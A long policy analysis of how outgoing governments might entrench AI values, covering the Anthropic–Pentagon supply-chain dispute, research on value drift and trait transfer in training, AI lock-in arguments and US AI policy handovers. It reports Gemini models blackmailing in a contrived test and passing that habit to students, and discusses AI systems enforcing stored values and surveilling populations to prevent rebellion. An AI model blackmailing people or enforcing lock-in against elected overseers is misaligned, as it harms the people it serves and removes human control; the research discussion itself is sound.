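Defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models with different safeguards from the civilian ones and a usage policy that dropped some restrictions. In September 2025 the department insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to give up every limit except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

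In February and March 2026, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The defence department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, but it instead used a rarely invoked statute on supply chain security, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". Government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains.

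Courts have disagreed about the designations, which the government made under two different laws. The California court struck one down in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the law depended on what the company did. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, which the government opposed in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to hear the case.

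The department won large concessions from Anthropic by bargaining but could not force it to make the last two. It could stop buying Claude but could not retrain it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Other developers might give in sooner, especially over matters with much lower stakes than autonomous weapons, such as the wording of an answer about gun control.

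A developer can also make a separate version of a model for the government, as with Claude Gov. An outgoing government's values might then never reach the model the public uses, and the next government could get rid of them by choosing another version. If the September ruling stands, a later administration could use the same reasoning against a supplier that kept restrictions the previous government had wanted, at least where it could claim a national security risk.

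### What later training changes

Further training may or may not remove a value that a developer has trained into a model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this through post-training. They took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families that had finished only their general training, and fine-tuned them on one of two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) or Alpaca (synthetic tasks). They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 92 percent of a sample of 100.

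Fine-tuning quickly changed the models' answers to political questions. On immigration, the smallest Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer after training on WildChat, and that likelihood was already near its peak 9 percent of the way through training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral, but its chance of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. The results differed because 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

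The researchers then applied preference optimisation with two standard datasets and concluded that it changed the models' values very little. The better and worse answers in those datasets differ mostly in style, so training on them does little to shift a model's views. A few shifts were larger, however. With one method, the chance of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 27 points.

To see what a deliberate attempt could do, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The results on immigration depended heavily on the training method:

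- PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, changed the chance of a supportive answer by no more than two points. It moved the model further when the researchers weakened the penalty.
- DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, raised that chance by 53 points when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, which the fine-tuned model seldom expressed, it moved the model only part of the way.
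- SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, raised the chance by 15 points when the data favoured support.

If these results carry over to a change of government, a successor that accepts its supplier's routine updates will probably inherit most of the old values. One that pays for training aimed at those values can shift them, but might get only partway if it uses the wrong method. The experiment did not test the most obvious remedy, a second round of fine-tuning designed to reverse the first. This could work fast, since the first round did. The experiment also used only small models, with at most eight billion parameters.

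Fine-tuning seems to matter just as much in large commercial models. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers fine-tuned two Gemini models without later stages such as reinforcement learning, then compared them with the released versions. The results were very similar on tests of refusals, cheating on programming tasks and other safety traits. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Safety traits also differ from political values, but a successor looking for the source of a slant should probably start with the fine-tuning data.

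### What passes to the next model

Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a government that waits a year will usually have a different model. Replacement removes the old values only if the new model doesn't learn them again. Developers may reuse the old specification and training data, which a new government can at least ask them to change. They also train new models on answers written by older ones, and values passed on this way are harder to remove.

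Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes another experiment that shows the difficulty. Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from different "teacher" models. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash picked up two of Pro's odd habits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. It didn't pick them up when the answers came from models outside the Gemini family.

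The researchers then tried to remove the habits. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the model's doubts about the year, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed the problem. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than one percent of the total, increased blackmail. Google published this as an informal update with preliminary results, and the researchers still don't know exactly which features of the data carry the habits.

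Political values might behave differently. If they don't, the old slant could return even after a new government had its supplier delete every training example about gun control, because the training data would still contain the old model's answers on other subjects. Replacing those with new answers from another model would work better.

A model can also pick up a trait from unrelated data, a process called subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model instructed to love cats produced lists of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers started to prefer cats. If a definition of neutrality could spread this way, nobody would find it by reading the training data.

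In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in open models. In one test, training a model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 9 to 50 percent. When the researchers removed the system prompt they had used in training, the share was only 13 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training only a small add-on. Cloud's team had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning methods are not public, so LoRA may not explain every case.

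Ordinary text can carry hidden preferences too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model that was told to love a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text said the writer disliked it. A preference for an animal is much simpler than a view of what counts as political balance, so these results are a weaker guide than Google's to what a government would face. Google's students also started from a different model than their teacher, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain what they inherited.

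A successor may be able to detect some of the values trained into a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its internal signals that reveal the subject, and that researchers can find these traces with simple tools. Broad post-training on thousands of subjects could be harder to read. A government that can use a model only through the developer's website or software can't inspect its internal signals and would have to ask the developer to do it.

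### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and a later government can't find every copy. An outgoing government could pay for a model trained on its values and release the weights in its final week. This would be harder to reverse than any of the laws, orders and contracts in the earlier table.

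But publishing a model doesn't require anyone to use it. The new government can tell its offices to switch to another model, and the old one will gradually fall behind newer ones. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain them, as Bhatia and colleagues did with the open Llama and Qwen models in their experiments. The AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity released a version that answers questions about those subjects in February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published the original.

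Releasing a model's weights openly permanently preserves a version of the government's values, but doesn't force its successor to adopt them. It could still be worthwhile for a party that expects to be in opposition, because schools or regional governments run by its allies could keep using the model without the new government's help, unless the law prohibited it. Open weights would therefore be a much bigger obstacle to a successor that wanted the values gone everywhere than to one that only wanted to change what its own offices used.

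### Whether advanced AI could preserve values exactly

Everything so far assumes that people keep replacing models and can choose what the next ones value. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could make this assumption false. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that lasting control would be feasible but make no claim about how likely it is.

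Their argument starts with storage. Later generations have to guess what a constitution's writers would have thought about new problems, but they could question an AI system that had learned those writers' values in detail. Computers can store such a system almost without error by keeping several copies and correcting any digit that differs from the majority. For example, if each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. Keeping copies in different places would also protect against fires and earthquakes.

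The stored values then have to guide what an institution does, so AI systems would replace the human staff, whose own goals can get in the way. This requires giving the AI systems the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do, and keeping those goals from changing as the systems learn. Proposed safeguards include consulting a fresh copy of the original system on difficult decisions, testing the working systems regularly, and taking majority votes among systems with slightly different experience.

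Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Assuming it has no serious military or economic rival, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and prevent a rebellion. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides. These AI systems would be built to obey the original values, which would remove the difficulty Levinson raised about Ulysses and the mast.

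The paper expresses confidence that the values could be stored and the institution defended, but less confidence that the AI systems could be kept loyal over time. It argues that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, particularly if it was willing to stop making technological progress. It could still hold elections, since people could build an institution that resisted every source of change except a few they approved of, such as voting.

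In a 2025 essay for Forethought, William MacAskill suggests that leaders could lock in their power permanently in stages. If they secured power for ten years, they could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This could happen within a single country, but the lock-in would last only if the country kept its share of world power.

An elected government that leaves office can't make its AI values permanent just by training them into models, because its rival controls the next ten years. It would also need to leave behind AI systems that already had the power to enforce those values against the new ministers, which would be much closer to a coup than to a contract clause.

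The economist Robin Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, from a 2022 book, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says living forever doesn't give anyone stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values change. Software can last forever, but people keep changing it, and it stops working properly as its surroundings change. Immortality doesn't produce a single ruler either, since many immortal beings could compete. Hanson thinks only a sudden leap in one AI system's abilities could let it take over the world, and he doubts this will happen. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in could create one itself.

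Hanson's point about software is a weak objection to storage, because an exact copy of a model can sit unchanged on a disk for decades. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the copy would stay in charge, because someone has to keep running it, connect it to new systems and choose it over newer models. The 2023 argument addresses this by assuming a power so dominant that it could safely stop upgrading. If an ordinary government stopped, its hospitals and army would fall behind those of other countries.

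The Google experiment also suggests that today's developers can't copy values exactly from one model to the next. The student models doubted the date less often than their teachers did, but blackmailed more often. A government can preserve a model's values exactly by keeping the old model, or it can have an up-to-date model with roughly similar values. No one has shown how to give an up-to-date model exactly the same values, though this could change if developers learn to control a model's values precisely.

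*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a four-year term would contain forty years of progress. This would help ministers entrench their AI values by giving them far more chances to make decisions that are hard to reverse. But it would also weaken that entrenchment, because any particular model they left behind would be out of date almost at once.

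### When training is a stronger lock than law

With current technology, values trained into a model are usually easier to undo than a statute. A new government can change its supplier, add a system prompt or pay for more fine-tuning without needing 60 votes in the Senate. Even if it does nothing, the next few model updates may partly undo the earlier training.

Values trained into a model can be harder to undo than a statute if the next government doesn't know they are there. Statutes are public, so new ministers can read them and decide what to repeal. They may not notice a slant in a model's answers, especially if officials still use tests that the last government designed.

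A calculation with invented numbers shows how much detection could matter. In the starting case of the earlier formula, a successor had a 40 percent chance of repealing a statute on AI values. If it had a 50 percent chance of noticing a trained value and a 70 percent chance of removing one it had noticed, the chance of reversal would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent, so the trained value would be slightly more likely to survive than the statute. If better testing raised the chance of noticing to 90 percent, the chance of reversal would be 63 percent. The outgoing government also has to trust the developer's staff to keep the value secret, and a published specification would make it harder to hide.

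Switching suppliers may not help if they all trained their models on answers from the same older model. The new government would then have to pay for new training data, and might wait months for the result. Trained-in values also last longer when offices can't easily replace a model and only its developer can retrain it, because the developer can refuse, delay or charge a high price.

A departing government could pass a statute requiring models to meet its definition, then pay suppliers to train models that do. Its successor would need votes to repeal the requirement, then money and technical help to change the models. For the ministers in the opening example, combining the two measures would be much safer than using either alone, provided they still had the votes to pass the statute.

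## What American majorities have done with AI policy before handing over power

Control of the American government has changed hands twice since AI became a regular subject of federal policy, and a third change is under way. Donald Trump handed the presidency to Joe Biden on 20 January 2021, and Biden handed it back on 20 January 2025. The Senate also changed parties both times. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The Republican majorities remain in place until 3 January 2027, and Trump stays in office until January 2029.

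The table includes some early measures by the same governments for comparison, because a December AI memo is little evidence of entrenchment if the president had been issuing such memos every few months. It shows the number of days until 20 January for the first two handovers and until 3 January 2027 for the third.

| Handover | Measure | Days before | Instrument | Value content | Innocent explanation for the timing | Fate |
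|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Trump's first AI order | 709 | Executive order | Slight | Not late | Kept |
| 2021 | Memo M-21-06 on regulating AI | 64 | Budget office memo | General: fairness, safety, light regulation | Overdue since 2019 | Left in place, mostly ignored |
| 2021 | Executive Order 13960 on agencies' own AI | 48 | Executive order | General: accuracy, privacy, civil rights | Companion to the memo, but no deadline | Kept |
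| 2021 | National AI Initiative Act | 19 | Statute | Slight: "trustworthy" AI | Part of the annual defence bill | Kept |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14110 | 448 | Executive order | Yes: safety, equity, civil rights | Not late | Revoked on day one |
| 2025 | Bills for the AI Safety Institute | 277 at introduction | Statute | Slight: safety testing | Both parties sponsored them | Never passed |
| 2025 | Memo M-24-18 on buying AI | 118 | Budget office memo | Yes: rights and safety terms | Due that day | Replaced in April 2025 |
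| 2025 | National security memorandum | 88 | Presidential memorandum | Yes: bans on some uses | Overdue since July | Under review from January 2025 |
| 2025 | AI chip export rule | 7 | Agency rule | None | Latest in a series since 2022 | Scrapped in May 2025 |
| 2025 | Federal land for data centres | 6 | Executive order | None | Rising demand for computing | Revoked in July 2025 |
| 2027 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 551 at defeat | Statute | Indirect | Not late | Struck out by the Senate |
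| 2027 | Executive Order 14365 | 388 | Executive order | Yes: "truthful outputs" | Preemption had just failed in Congress | In force |
| 2027 | FTC statement on preemption | 186 at proposal | Policy statement | Yes: "truthful outputs" | Due in March 2026 | Still a proposal in late November |
| 2027 | Permitting and data-centre law | 31 | Statute | None | Both parties wrote it | In force |
| 2027 | Chip export limits | Not yet passed | Statute | None | The Nvidia scandal | Pending on 4 December |

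### Trump to Biden, 2020–21

In February 2019 Trump gave the budget office 180 days to advise agencies on regulating AI. The office published a draft in January 2020 and the final memo, M-21-06, on 17 November, two weeks after Trump lost the election and fifteen months after the deadline. In the memo, the office told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly held back AI and to consider ten principles, including fairness, transparency and safety.

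On 3 December Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI. It required their systems to be accurate, secure and understandable, and to respect privacy and civil rights. It also required agencies to list their uses of AI. The 2019 order had set no deadline for any of this, so the timing is harder to explain innocently than the memo's. But Trump again used an instrument that Biden could revoke on his own.

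The most durable late measure, the National AI Initiative Act, came largely from Congress rather than Trump. Members of both parties introduced it in March 2020, and Congress later added it to the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The act created a White House office to coordinate AI research and required NIST to write what became its AI Risk Management Framework.

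A second statute, the AI in Government Act, became law on 27 December as part of a large spending bill. It required the budget office to advise agencies on using AI, including how to reduce illegal discrimination. Biden's 2024 memo and Trump's 2025 replacement both relied on this act, but each president used it to apply his own values, and the memos differed on equity.

On his first day in office, Biden revoked Trump's September 2020 order restricting what agencies and federal contractors could teach in diversity training. He could have revoked Executive Order 13960 that day too. Both were executive orders, so legal form doesn't explain why only one survived. Democrats strongly objected to the diversity order but had little objection to accurate, lawful AI. Biden's own AI order later built on the lists of agencies' AI uses that Trump's order had started.

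M-21-06 probably survived because hardly any agencies followed it, which left a new president little reason to repeal it. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford found in 2022 that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published the plans it required. AI was also a minor political issue in January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither side had much to gain from fighting over the memo.

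### Biden to Trump, 2024–25

Biden signed his main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, a year before the election. It required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also told agencies to protect civil rights and advance equity when using AI.

The order set dozens of deadlines, and much of what followed was done to meet them. The budget office issued its memo on agencies' use of AI on 28 March 2024. It then had 180 days to address agencies' purchases of AI, and it issued a second memo, M-24-18, on the last day. The national security memorandum of 24 October was three months late. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

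Biden's two biggest AI measures after the election limited which countries could buy advanced chips and offered companies federal land. Neither addressed AI values. The Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI in medical devices on 7 January 2025 that covered bias, but the draft was not binding.

Biden's officials may have thought more orders would be pointless. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, so the officials could expect Trump to revoke anything similar. The chance of reversal in the earlier formula was close to 1 however many orders Biden signed, and only a statute would have lowered it much.

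Some members of Congress tried to write one part of Biden's AI policy into law. His Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models, but no law protected it. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to authorise the institute in April 2024. In September, a House committee approved a similar bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. In October, more than 60 companies and other groups asked Congress to act before the end of the year. Congress left the institute out of the December defence bill, and Republicans who disliked it only had to wait until their party took control of the Senate.

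This attempt at a more durable form is poor evidence of a plan to protect Democratic values. It fits insurance theory in that the election was close, but it began almost seven months before the vote, Republicans sponsored it, and the institute's main job was to test for dangers that worried both parties.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to review everything done under Biden's order. The Commerce Department dropped the export rule two days before companies had to start complying. The safety institute survived without a statute, but the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By May 2026 the center had begun making voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for national security risks,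 according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

### Preemption before the 2026 election

Republicans began trying to override state AI laws soon after they took full control in January 2025. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and others tried again, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported them, but in early December Scalise admitted that the defence bill wasn't the best place for the measure.

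On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a group of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money and told other agencies to consider withholding grants. Some Republicans objected, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who said "an executive order can't block states".

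The order expresses its AI values in the phrase "truthful outputs". It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that distort such outputs, and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a statement on the same subject. The argument is that a state forces a developer to deceive customers when it makes the developer change an accurate answer, perhaps to avoid unequal results for different races, and that the federal ban on deception should therefore prevail. But someone has to decide which answer was truthful. If a hiring model gives men higher scores because of past hiring, one side may call the scores accurate and the other may call them biased.

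By May 2026 the Commerce Department's review and the FTC's statement were both overdue. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft statement. Under the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast, federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflicted with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

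By then, Colorado had replaced its act. The original law, from 2024, required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker version on 14 May before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change, but Colorado had already delayed the law in 2025, and Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it.

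The White House also wanted a statute. In a non-binding, four-page framework of 20 March 2026, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025, published a draft bill to turn the December order into law. She presented it as protecting children, creators, conservatives and communities, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A statute protecting conservatives from AI bias would be the closest that a party in these three cases has come to putting its own AI values into durable law. But Blackburn proposed it eight months before the election, and Congress hasn't passed it.

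Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, which gives supporters of preemption a reason that doesn't depend on elections. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The administration has opposed Republican state bills too. In February 2026 a White House office called a Utah Republican's AI safety bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the state senate.

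The preemption campaign doesn't look like a last-minute rush. House Republicans put their boldest proposal, the ten-year moratorium, into the budget bill in May 2025, about four months after Trump took office and almost eighteen months before the election. The main House proposals in 2026 were more modest. A June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and a July bill covered only three subjects.

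An early start doesn't fully rule out that Republicans acted because they expected to lose power. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm election, so they could have expected losses from the day Trump took office. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that AI companies also wanted a moratorium quickly, because AI was becoming less popular and politicians would soon demand more from them. This resembles Hirschl's account of business leaders who try to protect their interests while they still have allies in power, except that the threat comes from public opinion in both parties.

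### The lame-duck session of 2026

The outgoing Congress returned on 9 November. Jones Walker had warned that preemption could reappear in these weeks, because its supporters had repeatedly looked for a must-pass bill to attach it to. The obvious candidates were the annual defence bill and a bill to replace the funding that expires on 11 December.

As of 4 December, no report had described a preemption clause, a definition of neutrality or any other provision setting AI values in either bill. Congress had not yet released the final defence bill, so it could still contain one. In the executive branch, GSA's new contract clause included some terms on AI values, but GSA had weakened the ones on neutrality before the election.

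A defeated majority needs help from the winners to pass most laws. Republicans don't have 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats who dislike a bill can wait until January. The permitting law shows what can pass under these conditions. It speeds up approval of energy projects and data centres, and requires new data centres to plan how to pay for the extra electricity they need. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the Senate version, which passed 62 to 33 on 20 November. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reports that 14 Democrats and one independent voted for it. If those 15 had voted against it, it would have failed by one vote.

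*Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Trump signed the bill on 3 December and thanked its Democratic sponsors by name. The law was durable, concerned AI and came late in the term, but it didn't settle any AI values, and its sponsors had introduced it in September.

The limits on chip exports look more like a rush. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add three measures to the defence bill. They would block sales of the most advanced chips to China, require ways of tracking exported chips, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The final text should settle whether the sales ban is permanent, as Lau and colleagues describe it, or lasts at least 18 months, as Eastland does.

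*Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in the Business Times, argues that the coming Democratic majority gave Republican leaders an incentive to fix their own terms now. That may be part of the reason, but the Nvidia scandal in November explains the timing better. Supporters had also tried to put a similar measure into the previous year's defence bill, long before the election. Leading Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren want the limits too, and the measures mainly restrict presidents, starting with Trump, so they are an odd way for Republicans to constrain Democrats.

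The funding bill would be a weak way to entrench AI values, because conditions on spending normally last only as long as the funding. Congress could use the bill to stop agencies from spending money on certain AI tests or on lawsuits against states. But a full-year bill would run until the end of September 2027, and by then Democrats would be writing the next one. A condition would last longer if Congress explicitly made it permanent.

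### The rewriting of the FRONTIER Act

Democrats have also changed their plans for AI law since the election. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, pay for independent audits and report serious incidents. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The bill revives one of the main ideas of Biden's order, which Trump revoked, and uses the same threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

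The July version barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas covered by the act: openness about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. The clause targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

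On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with a floor. If the federal act gave developers fifteen days to report an incident, a floor would let a state require reports within three days, which the July clause would have prevented. A floor can still cause disputes. If a state law were stricter on audits but looser on reporting, somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

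Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. Obernolte's office had promoted the July bill as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

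Trahan had begun narrowing the preemption before the election gave her more freedom. The June draft had alarmed progressive groups, which urged her to reconsider the three-year pause on state action, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). That same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it. She and Obernolte narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation, according to a press release from her office on Capitol Releases. The November outline narrowed it further.

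A floor would give Democrats some protection if they lost Congress again, just as a ceiling would for Republicans worried about losing it. Democrats will have 30 governorships, and the states they run could keep stricter rules whatever happened in Washington. A later Republican majority would usually need 60 Senate votes to turn the floor into a ceiling.

But if the bill passed soon, the official running the system would be appointed by Trump's commerce secretary, who could also order a company to suspend a dangerous model. Giving the secretary these powers is hard to explain if Democrats mainly want to protect their own AI values. The bill also contains no test of political balance or truthfulness. Trump could veto it, and unless the current Congress passes it by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

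### The same test for both parties

Neither party has clearly met the strictest test of entrenchment in these handovers. That test requires a government to adopt a contested AI value commitment after it has reason to expect defeat, in a form harder to undo than it had used before. In 2020 Trump issued general principles in an ordinary executive order and memo, and the AI statutes passed late in his term came from both parties in Congress. In 2024 Biden's AI measures that expressed values mostly followed deadlines set the year before, and the bills for the AI safety institute failed. Since November 2026 the Republican majority has worked on data centres and chips.

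A looser test would count some actions by both parties. Trump issued his December 2020 order after he had lost, with no deadline to meet, and the attempt to authorise the safety institute would have made part of Biden's policy harder to undo. On preemption, the looser test would count Blackburn's draft against the Republicans and Trahan's floor against the Democrats, because each would help its own party after a defeat. An assessor who counts only one of these two proposals is judging whether its values are good, which is a separate question.

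Three handovers are too few to show that such moves are rare. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of producing a clear case, there would be none in three about 12 percent of the time. With a 63 percent chance, there would still be none about 5 percent of the time. The third handover isn't over, and if only the first two are counted, even a 78 percent chance would produce no clear case about 5 percent of the time.

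The three handovers also differ in how much AI mattered to voters. In 2021 few voters had an opinion about it. By November 2026, 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The parties now have more to gain from controlling AI values than they did in either earlier transition. A third Trump-era handover in January 2029 would be a better test than any of these, because a president could be leaving office while AI is near the centre of politics.

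An outgoing government can also act in ways that published laws and orders don't record. For example, if officials privately persuaded a developer to train a model to follow their definition of neutrality, the table would not include that.

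## Which late commitments are legitimate

A late measure can help the party that passes it and still be fair. Judging proposals like Blackburn's draft and Trahan's floor requires standards that supporters of either party could use.

### Lost elections and unfinished terms

The first objection to late entrenchment is that voters have chosen a new government, or are about to, and a measure that binds that government takes away part of their choice.

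Senator George Norris argued that the old lame-duck sessions of Congress threatened democratic accountability because many of the members had retired or lost their seats, according to *Legislative Shirking in the Pre-Twentieth Amendment Era* (2008). Those sessions could last three months. The Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, shortened them by bringing the start of the new Congress forward to 3 January, but it didn't abolish them. Ackerman, in *Is the Lame-Duck Congress Constitutional?*, blames the remaining gap on a dispute between the House and Senate over the amendment's text. Rubin (2021), in *Grounding the Lame Duck*, argues that Congress and the courts have a right, and arguably a duty, to stop radical acts by presidents in their final months in office.

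The case against a late commitment is strongest when voters have rejected the measure itself. President Warren Harding's plan to subsidise shipbuilding was a deciding issue in the 1922 congressional elections, and its supporters lost badly. Harding pressed the outgoing Congress to pass it anyway, as Roll Call's *Lame Ducks a Long Not So Honorable Tradition* (2004) recounts. The House passed the bill, but a Senate filibuster killed it.

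Democrats had just lost the House when the 2010 lame-duck session began. Nagle (2012), in *Lame Duck Logic*, counts 51 members who had been defeated in November, six who had lost primaries and 48 who were retiring, together about a fifth of Congress. In December the Senate approved a nuclear arms treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Nagle thinks such busy sessions defeat the purpose of the Twentieth Amendment, according to History News Network's *The Teary, Busy, Ugly Lame Duck Congress*. But the election had turned mainly on the economy and health care, so it is hard to say that voters had rejected the treaty.

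AI values are usually closer to the treaty than to the ship subsidy. Many Americans told pollsters in November 2026 that AI affected their vote, but that doesn't show which definition of neutrality they wanted.

One reason to let governments act late is that officials are elected for a whole term. If they lost authority as their poll numbers fell, a country could go a year without anyone entitled to make a difficult decision, and pollsters would have undue power.

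Some protections are also most valuable when a hostile successor is near. Levinson describes the theory that a people can govern itself better by committing in advance to respect civil liberties, because in a war or a panic it may otherwise do things it later regrets. A government that expects its successor to turn public chatbots into party propaganda could make the same argument for banning this while it can. But nearly every losing government thinks its rival is dangerous, and Hirschl's work on threatened elites gives good reason to distrust those who start supporting rights just as they lose power.

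### Whether a locked statute is special

American law rejects statutes that forbid their own repeal. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that the law should accept them unless they break some other constitutional rule.

One example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and says that only a two-thirds vote can repeal the ban. A later majority might try to repeal the voting rule and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by making the two-thirds rule apply to itself.

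Now suppose that Congress leaves bicycles legal but replaces the park's smooth concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants cyclists back has to pay for new paths. Both laws frustrate that majority, one by requiring more votes than it has and the other by requiring more money than it will spend. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow the gravel but forbid the voting rule.

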